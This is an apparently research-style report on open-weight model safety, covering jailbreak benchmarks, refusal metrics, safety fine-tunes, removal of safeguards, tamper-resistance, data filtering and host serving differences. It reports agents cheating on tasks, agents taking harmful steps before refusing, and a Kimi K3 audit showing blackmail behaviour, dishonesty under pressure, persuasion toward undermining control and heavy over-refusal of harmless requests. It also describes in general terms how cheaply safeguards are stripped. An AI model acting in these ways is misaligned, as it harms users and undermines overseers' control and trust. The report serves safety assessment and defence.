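On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a much larger comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of the chemical attempts and 2.9% of the biological ones succeeded. For Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

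News coverage presented the tracker as bad news for open models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) put them last, but the finding concerned how models behave as autonomous agents. One of the main agent tests measures cheating on ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. Being closed did not guarantee good behaviour on that test, since Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

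Gray Swan's public attack contests are more relevant to jailbreaks. In November's contest, participants succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, and on 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, so this result is consistent with the view that open-weight models are easier to break, but two models at the extremes aren't enough to estimate the average gap.

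### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they compare open-weight models with different closed ones. A study that averages Grok's results with those of Claude and GPT will find a much smaller gap than one that uses only the best closed service.

The difficulty of the test matters at least as much. The cloud company Ubicloud found that three of four models refused 96% to 99% of the harmful requests in one public test, and that no stored attack from another public test worked on them. Kimi and Nemotron scored within 1.4 points of Claude overall. Developers have had years to train against these tests, so similar scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who adapts. Gray Swan's private questions and human contestants are harder to prepare for.

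Studies also differ in how they count refusals, and open-weight models vary widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests. On 3 December 2026, the evaluation company Arena published an agent-safety ranking of 15 open-weight models and no closed ones. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each to every model five times, in a sandbox without internet access. The models complied in 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. The result of a comparison that included only one or two open-weight models would therefore depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

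Counting a request as a failure if the model complied at least once in five runs raises the average failure rate from 15% to 28.8%, and MiniMax's from 44.2% to 68.3%. If every request were equally likely to succeed on each run, the rates would have been about 56% and 95%. They are lower because, as with tool-use tasks, some requests succeed far more often than others. An attacker with unlimited attempts therefore gains less from repetition than those higher figures suggest, but still gains a lot.

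It is also harder to define a refusal for agents. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model eventually refused but had already taken a step towards the task. Chen and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software, which often carried out harmful actions before declining. A grader would count these cases as refusals after reading only the final message, but not after checking what happened to the files or the money. Models that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of Arena's runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text, so testing only chat answers may miss many failures.

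Finally, a model can look resistant because it refuses too much. A model that refuses everything scores well on a test without harmless requests, much as one that never answers scores well on hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and combines the results into one score that gives more weight to refusing the harmful ones.

These differences in design explain most of the apparent conflict. Open-weight models do about as well as typical closed models on familiar tests of direct requests. They do considerably worse than the best closed services against persistent attackers, partly because those services have extra layers of protection.

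### Do newer open-weight models hold up better?

Resistance to jailbreaks may improve from one release to the next. The 2025 monitoring project tracked a risk index that combined capability and safety scores. For the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, the index for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early in the year covered and then fell. Since newer models are generally more capable, the fall probably reflects better refusals. But the project also found that reasoning models were about as safe as older kinds of model despite being far more capable, so safety did not automatically improve with capability.

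By July 2026, F5 Labs had given Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra a score of 83.68 and Qwen3.5-397B a score of 81.13. Both were ahead of GPT-5.5, at 78.47, but behind Anthropic's best models, at about 93. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, one of the most capable open-weight models at the time, scored only 46.58. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) concluded that some open-weight developers were closing the security gap, while others were releasing powerful models with hardly any protection. F5 sells security products, and it isn't obvious how its scores relate to the effort an attacker needs, but the variation between developers matches Arena's results.

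Moonshot's Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training, so any difference in refusals between the two comes from later training of a kind that outsiders could also attempt if they had the money. K3 had weak safeguards, at least for hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it helped with offensive cyber tasks without objecting when the British and American government institutes tested it. K3.1 Pro refuses most direct requests for dangerous help. In Arena's test it complied with 8.4% of them, the second-lowest rate of the 15 models. The two tests are too different to show how much the new training helped.

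Refusing direct requests is easier than resisting jailbreaks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused nearly all direct requests but was less reliable at refusing adversarial ones. DeepSeek's models show the same pattern across releases. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4-Pro refused every direct request but still had a publicly known weakness from V3.2.

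The DeepSeek result is evidence against expecting successor releases to repair jailbreaks as they repaired tool use. Customer demand and leaderboards give developers reasons to improve tool use. The jailbreak weakness was publicly known and, if anything, easier to find than the average tool-use fault, yet it remained in the next major version. It isn't clear from the outside whether DeepSeek tried to fix it.

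### Safety fine-tunes from outside developers

Outsiders can also make a released model more resistant to jailbreaks. Seven weeks after Llama 3 came out, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, published a hardened version of the 8-billion-parameter model. Their method disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content, whatever the request, whereas ordinary refusal training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. They aimed to protect against attacks that nobody had anticipated during training.

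DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, prompted more work of this kind because it complied with many harmful requests. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on only 1,000 examples in which a model reasons about a written safety policy before it answers. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2025) used 15,000 examples that R1 had generated under instructions to refuse where appropriate. Both teams trained smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had taught to imitate R1, not the full 671-billion-parameter model, which is far more expensive to fine-tune.

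| Fine-tune | Time after base release | Reported gain | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, on Llama 3 8B | 7 weeks | about 90% less compliance under a range of attacks not used in training | under 1% on tests of general ability |
| STAR-1, on small R1 models | 10 weeks | 40% better safety on average across four tests | 1.1% on average across five reasoning tests |
| RealSafe-R1, on small R1 models | 12 weeks | less harmful help, both for direct requests and under attack | little or no loss of reasoning ability |

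These times are about as short as the three months Groq and Glaive needed for tool use. But the comparison makes the safety work look better than it is, because Groq and Glaive caught up with a closed model, while the gains in this table are measured from each fine-tune's own starting point. A very weak model can improve a lot and still be much less resistant to jailbreaks than a closed service with classifiers and account bans.

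How much usefulness a model loses to safety training depends on how the training is done. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training could restore a reasoning model's refusals but made it worse at reasoning. The RealSafe team says it avoided this because its examples came from R1, so the training changed when the model refuses without pulling it away from its usual way of reasoning. Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. The STAR-1 team found that its models had started to refuse some of these, and produced a further set of about 900 harmless examples to counteract this.

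New attacks are the best test of whether resistance has improved, and they undercut the best early evidence within months. In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that experienced human testers had attacked several hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, including the one with circuit breakers. Automated attacks had succeeded against these models less than 10% of the time, but the human testers obtained prohibited help on more than 70% of the requests. The circuit-breaker model had previously been tested on attacks it wasn't trained on, unlike many safety fine-tunes, but those attacks were all automated.

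Closed developers face this problem too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, noted that attackers routinely find ways around new training defences, and that an attacker given ten attempts at one common kind of attack on leading models still succeeded about half the time. A closed developer can respond by adding or updating a classifier. The makers of a hardened open-weight model have to train and publish a new version, which helps only if people switch to it.

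The update also suggests that removing dangerous material from the data before initial training protects open-weight models more durably. Outsiders can't do this for a finished model, because it has already learned from that material. They can try to make the model unlearn it, but Bengio and colleagues describe this and similar methods as immature.

Safety fine-tunes mainly help people who want a safe model. A company that runs a public chatbot on open weights can choose a hardened version and put its own classifiers in front of it, which would give its customers much of the protection of a closed service. Someone who wants help with a weapon can download the original instead. Community hardening can close some of the gap for honest users, though only as fast as they adopt it, and the original model remains as easy to misuse as it was on release day.

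## How much does later fine-tuning weaken a model's safeguards?

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary job often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, even when nobody intends that. In one medical example, the refusal rate fell from 87% to 57.5%. People who remove refusals on purpose usually reduce the rate further, and they can do it quickly. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with its refusals removed appeared the day after Alibaba released the original. Of the known defences, keeping dangerous material out of the training data has held up best, though it's unclear whether this can work for hacking.

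### Accidental loss

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B on two harmless collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average than before. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues checked how well this finding holds up when researchers repeat the training.

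They removed any safety questions from the same two collections and used each to fine-tune two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They trained each combination of model and collection five times with different random seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested every saved version on 440 unsafe requests. In every combination, the tuned models complied with substantially more of these requests than the original did. The size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes, one Llama run complied with about 73% of the requests, and another with the same data and settings complied with about 82%. A difference of a few percentage points between two single fine-tunes could therefore be due to chance.

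Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and compliance rose far less. This suggests that most of the damage comes from new content or an unfamiliar format rather than from fine-tuning itself. They also found that compliance isn't always harmful. For example, one tuned Llama model "fulfilled" a request for hate speech with an essentially harmless reply.

A more practical example comes from *SafeTune* (2026), which introduces software for detecting and repairing this kind of loss. One of its test cases is a clinical assistant, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors:

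| Version | Refused harmful requests, HarmBench (%) | Refused harmful requests, AdvBench (%) | Medical exam questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 |
| After one quick repair | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 |

Compliance on HarmBench rose from 13% to 42.5%. The exam score barely changed, so a hospital that checked only that score would have missed the increase. A repair that adjusted the weights directly took 2.9 seconds and recovered about half of the lost refusals. But in a separate run, a stronger version of the repair cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

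Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safeguards by accident, but it does not always do so. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical fine-tunes with their base models. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their base models, three other families were less safe, and the effect on Google's MedGemma depended on the model's size. Overall, medical training did not significantly improve safety.

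One likely cause of the losses is that refusal training is shallow. Research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests that this training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights. Fine-tuning on thousands of answers that all begin helpfully could easily change both. A similar process may explain why the xLAM-2 models largely stopped asking for missing details after learning to complete tasks.

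A developer can take some precautions. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in several languages, recommends adding a few dozen of the original model's refusals to the training data, with five copies of each, and then checking whether the model refuses too many harmless requests. It also recommends repeating the safety tests in every language the model will serve, including any missing from the training data. Another model usually grades these tests, and it may judge a fine-tuned model's answers differently. To catch this, the study suggests also grading answers to some harmless requests and having a native speaker read a sample.

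Closed models can have the same problem when customers fine-tune them through the developer's service, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Screening the customer's data for harmful examples doesn't help much if harmless examples weaken the model's safeguards. But the developer still controls the safeguards outside the tuned model and can withdraw the model.

### Deliberate removal

People who want to remove a model's refusals can do so much more thoroughly. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment that cut Llama 2 models' refusals of unsafe requests from 100% to about 1%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the computing cost less than $200. Removal now takes less skill. According to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story carried by WYSU, it used to be work for a senior data scientist, but new software can do it in as little as a few minutes, and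 a $400 laptop is enough for some models.

The share of harmful requests that modified models comply with varies between tests. A 2025 survey of 8,608 modified models found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. In a July 2026 test of requests related to terrorism, two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100%. After Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

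Some people have good reasons to use these models. Security researchers may need a model that will discuss attacks, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a few large companies shouldn't decide what AI may say, and that unrestricted models would entrench existing power if only the powerful had them. The models are still just as useful to criminals, but the number of stripped models doesn't measure misuse, because people also make and use them for other reasons.

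### How many stripped models exist, and how soon do they appear?

The most detailed count of models with deliberately weakened safeguards is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The security company searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found 3,471 such models, excluding copies. It also found 8,164 copies, about 2.4 per original, that other people had compressed or converted, mostly to run on ordinary computers.

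Producers published about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when a tool that automated the process came out, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. They used the tool for a little over half of the new models, so production by other methods seems to have grown too. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original by March, and 61% of them had published only one.

Other counts use different definitions:

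- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or under 2%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. That is far more than 10a Labs' 89 a month, probably because it includes copies.
- NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.
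- Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, based on the labels that uploaders had attached to their models.

All of these counts are approximate. For example, 10a Labs had a language model sort the search results, and no person checked its accuracy. But the direction is clear, because every count that covers more than one date shows rapid growth.

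The number of models is also a poor measure of how many people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended a stripped model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New projects became more common from mid-2025, months before the jump in production of stripped models. The increase followed improvements in software for downloading and running models, so ease of use seems to have mattered more than supply.

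There is little dated evidence on how quickly versions stripped of their safeguards appear. The clearest timeline comes from a blog post by the company Engenious. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026. A stripped version appeared on 15 August and a copy for home computers on 16 August, and by 17 August people had downloaded the first stripped version 4,285 times. One day is probably close to the minimum, because a popular 27-billion-parameter model is an easy target. Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and Stokel-Walker found that someone was advertising an unrestricted version by 11 November, though an advertisement doesn't prove that the model works.

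The safety fine-tunes described earlier took 7 to 12 weeks, but repair doesn't have to be that slow. Those teams were developing new methods, whereas people stripping a model's safeguards can use a ready-made tool. *SafeTune*'s repair took seconds to run. If someone built an equally convenient tool for hardening models, repaired versions might appear as quickly as stripped ones.

### Are the largest models harder to strip?

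Most models stripped of their safeguards are small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a good home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Modifying a model that large takes far more hardware and expertise, and the results are less certain.

Researchers have removed some refusals from Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent removal. It is still unclear whether the newest and largest models can lose their safeguards and keep their full abilities. Removing safeguards can make a model worse at other tasks or change it in unexpected ways. In one experiment, two mid-sized models, each tested with and without its safeguards, made 21,600 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. Nothing in the task called for a refusal, but the versions without safeguards made measurably different decisions,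 and three of the differences appeared in both models.

Side effects like these matter most for long, difficult tasks, in which small errors accumulate. A stripped model that answers every question but is worse at planning might be less useful to an attacker than its refusal rate suggests. Tests of stripped models should therefore measure their capabilities as well as their refusal rates.

Most individuals also can't afford to run a stripped copy of a very large model at home. This barrier would disappear if a company or criminal group with enough hardware offered the stripped model as an online service.

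### Which defences survive further training?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences that developers can build into a model's weights and concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any of them, so a defence can only make harmful modification harder.

**Unlearning** is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but it often seems to hide the knowledge instead. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning.

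**Tamper-resistant training** is meant to make safeguards hard to remove, for example by simulating attacks during training and rewarding the model for staying safe afterwards. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. Methods that resist longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The results are weak partly because each method trains against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can choose one outside that range.

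**Data filtering** removes dangerous material before the initial training, so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 study, led by O'Brien, in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning.

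Filtering seems to work for broad areas of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as writing offensive text, which a model can relearn from a few examples. It has also failed for some narrow scientific topics, and one version was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hacking knowledge is particularly hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Developers also need to test modified copies of a model, since tests of the original can't show how easily its safeguards can be removed. Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Filtering or curating data for safety was mentioned for six families and tamper-resistant training for none, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss had a published test of harmful fine-tuning. Some developers may have done more than they reported.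 The tests are also hard to design, because a model that withstands one kind of modification may fail under another, and there is no agreed standard set yet.

### The asymmetry argument

The speed of repair matters less if the same openness helps attackers more than defenders. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A developer can't recall weights after publishing them, or make people install a fix.
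2. Only one person has to succeed in removing the safeguards, because everyone else can copy the result.
3. A repaired version protects only the people who choose to use it.
4. People who want to cause harm won't choose it.

If all four are true, community repair can't reduce deliberate misuse much, however good it becomes.

Few dispute that release is irreversible. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say that developers can't guarantee users will adopt fixes. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

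The claim that one success is enough is strong for small models. Suppose 300 people try to remove a model's safeguards and each has only a 1% chance of success. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But many people use the same few tools, so their attempts tend to succeed or fail together. A model that resists those tools could keep its safeguards for longer than this calculation implies.

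Once someone strips a model's safeguards, copying makes the change hard to undo. One account had published 936 stripped copies before its models disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs says that copies of these still circulate. But three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, so action against a few redistributors would affect far more of the supply than action against the many people who strip models. It might delay access for casual users, but probably not for determined ones.

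The premises about repair are true of misuse but not of accidents. Suppose a hardened version prevents 90% of harmful answers and 30% of users switch to it. If users are otherwise alike, harmful answers fall by 27%. That would be a real gain for customers of a medical chatbot. Among people who want help with a weapon, harmful answers would hardly fall at all. Repaired models are as easy to copy as ones stripped of their safeguards, so the difference comes from who wants each version.

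The argument also doesn't establish how much harm removing safeguards adds. Kimi K3, for instance, already helped with hacking when asked, so removing its safeguards would make it little more useful for hacking. Removal matters more for a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and contains dangerous information that is hard to find elsewhere.

### What changes if the model lacks the knowledge

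Data filtering is the best test of the asymmetry argument because it weakens the premise that one success is easy. Once its refusals are removed, a filtered model no longer refuses dangerous requests but lacks the knowledge to answer them. To restore that knowledge, someone has to obtain the dangerous material, recognise what is accurate and train the model on it.

Far fewer people can do that than can run an automated tool on a laptop. If only three people are able and willing, and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%, compared with 95% in the earlier example. The people best able to restore the knowledge also need the model's help least, because they already have that knowledge. An expert who succeeds could still publish the restored model, so filtering makes the first success harder but doesn't stop others from copying the result.

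It is uncertain how much harder filtering makes harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to get good training data, and they say nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. Users can also get around filtering without any training. O'Brien's team found that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Researchers have not yet tested whether a filtered model with a search engine could guide someone through a long project, which is much harder than answering a question from a supplied page.

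Moonshot's recent release shows why the way a developer removes a capability matters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) says the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so whatever K3 learned about hacking in its initial training is probably still in the new model.

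If Moonshot left out training examples that would have taught K3.1 Pro to write better exploits, someone who removes its refusals still has to teach it that skill. If Moonshot suppressed a skill the model already had, a small amount of further training might restore it, as it does after unlearning. Tests on modified copies could show which is closer to the truth. K3 is still available to download in either case.

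## Which versions do people run, and how well are they served?

A better version of a model helps only the people who run it, and download counts are a poor measure of how many people do. Hosting companies can also get very different results from identical weights. In the documented cases, hosts and software developers fixed the main serving faults between ten days and ten weeks after a model's release, usually sooner than anyone could have retrained it. But more than a year after the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, some hosts were still serving it at well below its full accuracy.

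### How identical weights give different results

A sound model can fail at tool use because of a faulty prompt template (the layout around each message) or a faulty parser. The parser finds a tool call in the model's reply and turns it into a request that other software can run. Hosts may also store the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory but rounds them more coarsely. The inference software, which runs the model, controls settings such as how long the model may reason before it has to answer.

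In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts with its own reference copy of each model, which it runs from the official weights with the developer's recommended settings. The tests cover tool calls, hard science questions and long documents. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calls, while the reference copy scored 37%. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 limited response length so tightly that they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. With the strictest limits, scores on the science questions were half the reference copy's or lower. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference copy within the margin of error, so large losses are avoidable.

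Even a careful tester may have to fix something before testing a model. Artificial Analysis runs its reference copy of Meta's Muse Spark Open with a correction to the tool-call parser, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*.

### The first two weeks of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Two days later, Liang (2025), in *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation*, reported that an OpenAI employee had already confirmed that correctness varied somewhat between hosts. Artificial Analysis then ran the same 30-question mathematics competition 32 times on each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores on two dates:

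| Host | 15 August (%) | 20 August (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed |

Azure's problem came from an old version of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models. That version ignored the setting for how hard the model should think, so every request got medium effort, even when the customer had asked for high. Microsoft had fixed this by the time Willison wrote, about ten days after the model's release.

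CompactifAI is a different case because it sells heavily compressed models. The company advertised that its compression kept the original accuracy, but its version typically got 11 of the 30 questions right, compared with 28 for the best hosts.

Hosts still differed after the quick repairs. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* gives autumn 2026 scores for 14 hosted versions of the model, as a percentage of the reference copy's accuracy. Seven scored 97% or more, and the other seven ranged from 72% (Google) to 93% (Azure). Amazon, which had been near the bottom in August 2025, scored 101%. Together had been among the leaders in mathematics but scored 77%. Its service may not have got worse, because the newer tests include tool calls and long documents, which a mathematics test can't check. DeepInfra offered two versions of the model, one at 84% and the other at 97%,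 so customers can't always tell what to expect from the host's name alone.

### Kimi K2's missing tool calls

Moonshot AI received many complaints about tool calls after it released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It responded with a public test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each host. The test measures the share of tool calls that are valid, meaning that they have the format the tool requires, and how closely the host matches Moonshot's own service on when to call a tool. The match is never perfect, because the model's output is partly random. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service matched each other about 84% of the time on the September version of K2, so the company accepts a match above 80%.

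These are some of the results for that version on 15 November 2025:

| Host or software | Valid tool calls (%) | Agreement on when to call (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100 | reference |
| Fireworks | 100 | 80 or more |
| vLLM, run without a host | 76.0 | 80 or more |
| SGLang, run without a host | 73.1 | 80 or more |
| Together | 72.0 | 80 or more |
| Groq | 100 | 69.5 |
| Nebius | 84.5 | 50.6 |

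Of the 12 outside hosts in the full results, five had no invalid calls, and four had invalid rates of 27% to 28%. Those four scored almost the same as SGLang, another free program for running models, so they may have used similar software without adding their own checks. If 72% of calls are valid and failures are independent, an agent that needs five calls will get five valid ones on the first try only 19% of the time. Groq and Nebius had a different problem. Nebius made about half as many calls as Moonshot, so checking only the calls it made would miss most of its failures.

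Moonshot sells its own hosting, so it has an interest in making rivals look bad, and its test treats its own service as correct. But an independent account supports the main finding and explains how the faults arose. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running the September version of Kimi K2 on vLLM and getting only 218 valid tool calls, when Moonshot's service got 1,286 from the same test. There were three faults:

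1. The template needed an instruction to add a marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's files explicitly list, and Kimi's files didn't list this one. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
2. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it to a list. The template expected text, so it printed the list's raw code into the prompt.
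3. The parser expected names such as "functions.search:2". The model sometimes wrote "search:2", especially if the conversation contained calls from another system, and the parser then threw away a usable call.

Moonshot corrected its template files, and the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. That closed about 74% of the gap to Moonshot's service without any retraining. Most of the remaining gap came from the model calling tools not included in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting what the model can write, and vLLM didn't yet have that feature.

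A host that serves one model well may still have trouble with the next. Moonshot tested hosts of K2 Thinking about nine days after the model's release. DeepInfra's share of valid calls was 87%, down from 100% on the September model, while AtlasCloud's rose from 72% to 96%.

By April 2026, Moonshot AI had concluded that differences between hosts were widespread. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the strange scores users reported to wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The company now enforces the right settings in its own service, gives hosts early access to new models, and publishes a longer set of tests. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is affordable for a hosting company but not for most of its customers.

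### Are serving faults quicker to fix than models?

The table compares these repairs with the retraining described in earlier sections.

| Change | Type | Time after the original release |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b on Azure | serving | about 10 days |
| gpt-oss-120b on Groq | serving | 15 days at most |
| Kimi K2 (September version) on vLLM | serving, partial | about 10 weeks at most |
| Safety fine-tunes of Llama 3 and small R1 models | retraining | 7 to 12 weeks |
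| Tool-use fine-tunes of Llama 3 | retraining | 3 months |
| Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 | successor release | 3 months |

The vLLM figure is an upper limit because the repair may have been finished well before the corrected result appeared in Moonshot's table of 15 November. Most of the delay in such cases probably comes from finding the fault. Azure needed a software update, and Kimi's template needed a few changed lines, whereas retraining takes data, computing time and new tests even after the fault is found.

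The typical serving fault probably takes longer to fix than these did, because these affected popular models with public benchmarks, and somebody noticed, diagnosed and wrote about them. A fault that lowers a less popular model's score by five points may last as long as people use the model. Better serving also can't take a model beyond what its weights can do, so it doesn't help a model that guesses when it should ask.

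### The same model on two hosts

Serving choices can change safety results even when nothing is broken. In the August 2026 audit of Kimi K3, Agarwal got very different results from Moonshot's service, which had reasoning and a filter turned on, than from Together's, which had both turned off.

| Result | Moonshot (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour in a blackmail scenario | 4 | 22–26 |
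| Honesty under pressure to mislead | 94 | 51 |
| Attempts at persuasion on "undermining control" topics | 7 | 95 |
| Harmless requests refused | 70 | 4 |

K3 looks honest but far too prone to refuse in the first column, and nearly the opposite in the second. Agarwal attributes the refusals mainly to Moonshot's filter, since most of the harmless prompts got an empty response. The filter wasn't the only thing that changed, so the other differences have no single clear cause.

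The audit ran each blackmail configuration only 100 times, and the 95% interval for the 4% figure is about 1% to 10%. Those runs are enough to show a real difference between the two configurations, but not to estimate how K3 behaves in general. Artificial Analysis listed 11 hosts for K3, and Agarwal tested only two.

Hardware and software may affect a model's results even when no filter is applied. In security tests of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the blogger Nils Durner found differences of 10 percentage points or more between a data-centre chip running vLLM and a consumer graphics card running different software. This is another reason to retest a model whenever its serving setup changes.

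### Which versions people download

Serving repairs also have to reach users. Moonshot's corrected template doesn't help someone who downloaded Kimi K2 earlier and never replaced the files. A fine-tune that fixes a model's behaviour likewise helps only the people who use it, and they first have to find it among an enormous number of alternatives.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of downloads, covers 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Half of them were of 2,875 models, each among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. More than a million models, over half of those on the site, had fewer than 200 downloads each and together made up 2.4% of the total. A new community fine-tune is likely to be in this second group, however good it is.

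Compressed copies made up 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights, rose from 6.1% of downloads in 2023 to 8.8% in 2025. We can't work out the share of unmodified originals from these figures, because a compressed copy can also be a fine-tune and some fine-tuning methods leave no label. The figures also cover every kind of model on the site, and only about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text.

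Three groups that convert models for particular programs or computers accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025, counting only models created in that year. The largest, which prepares models for the desktop program LM Studio, accounted for about 16% of downloads. Persuading such a group to offer a repaired version could therefore do more than persuading thousands of individual users to switch to one, although one of the three groups mainly serves image generation.

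Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. In their example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of these, 18 came directly from the original: 13 compressed copies and 5 fine-tunes. The other 128 descended from two of those fine-tunes.

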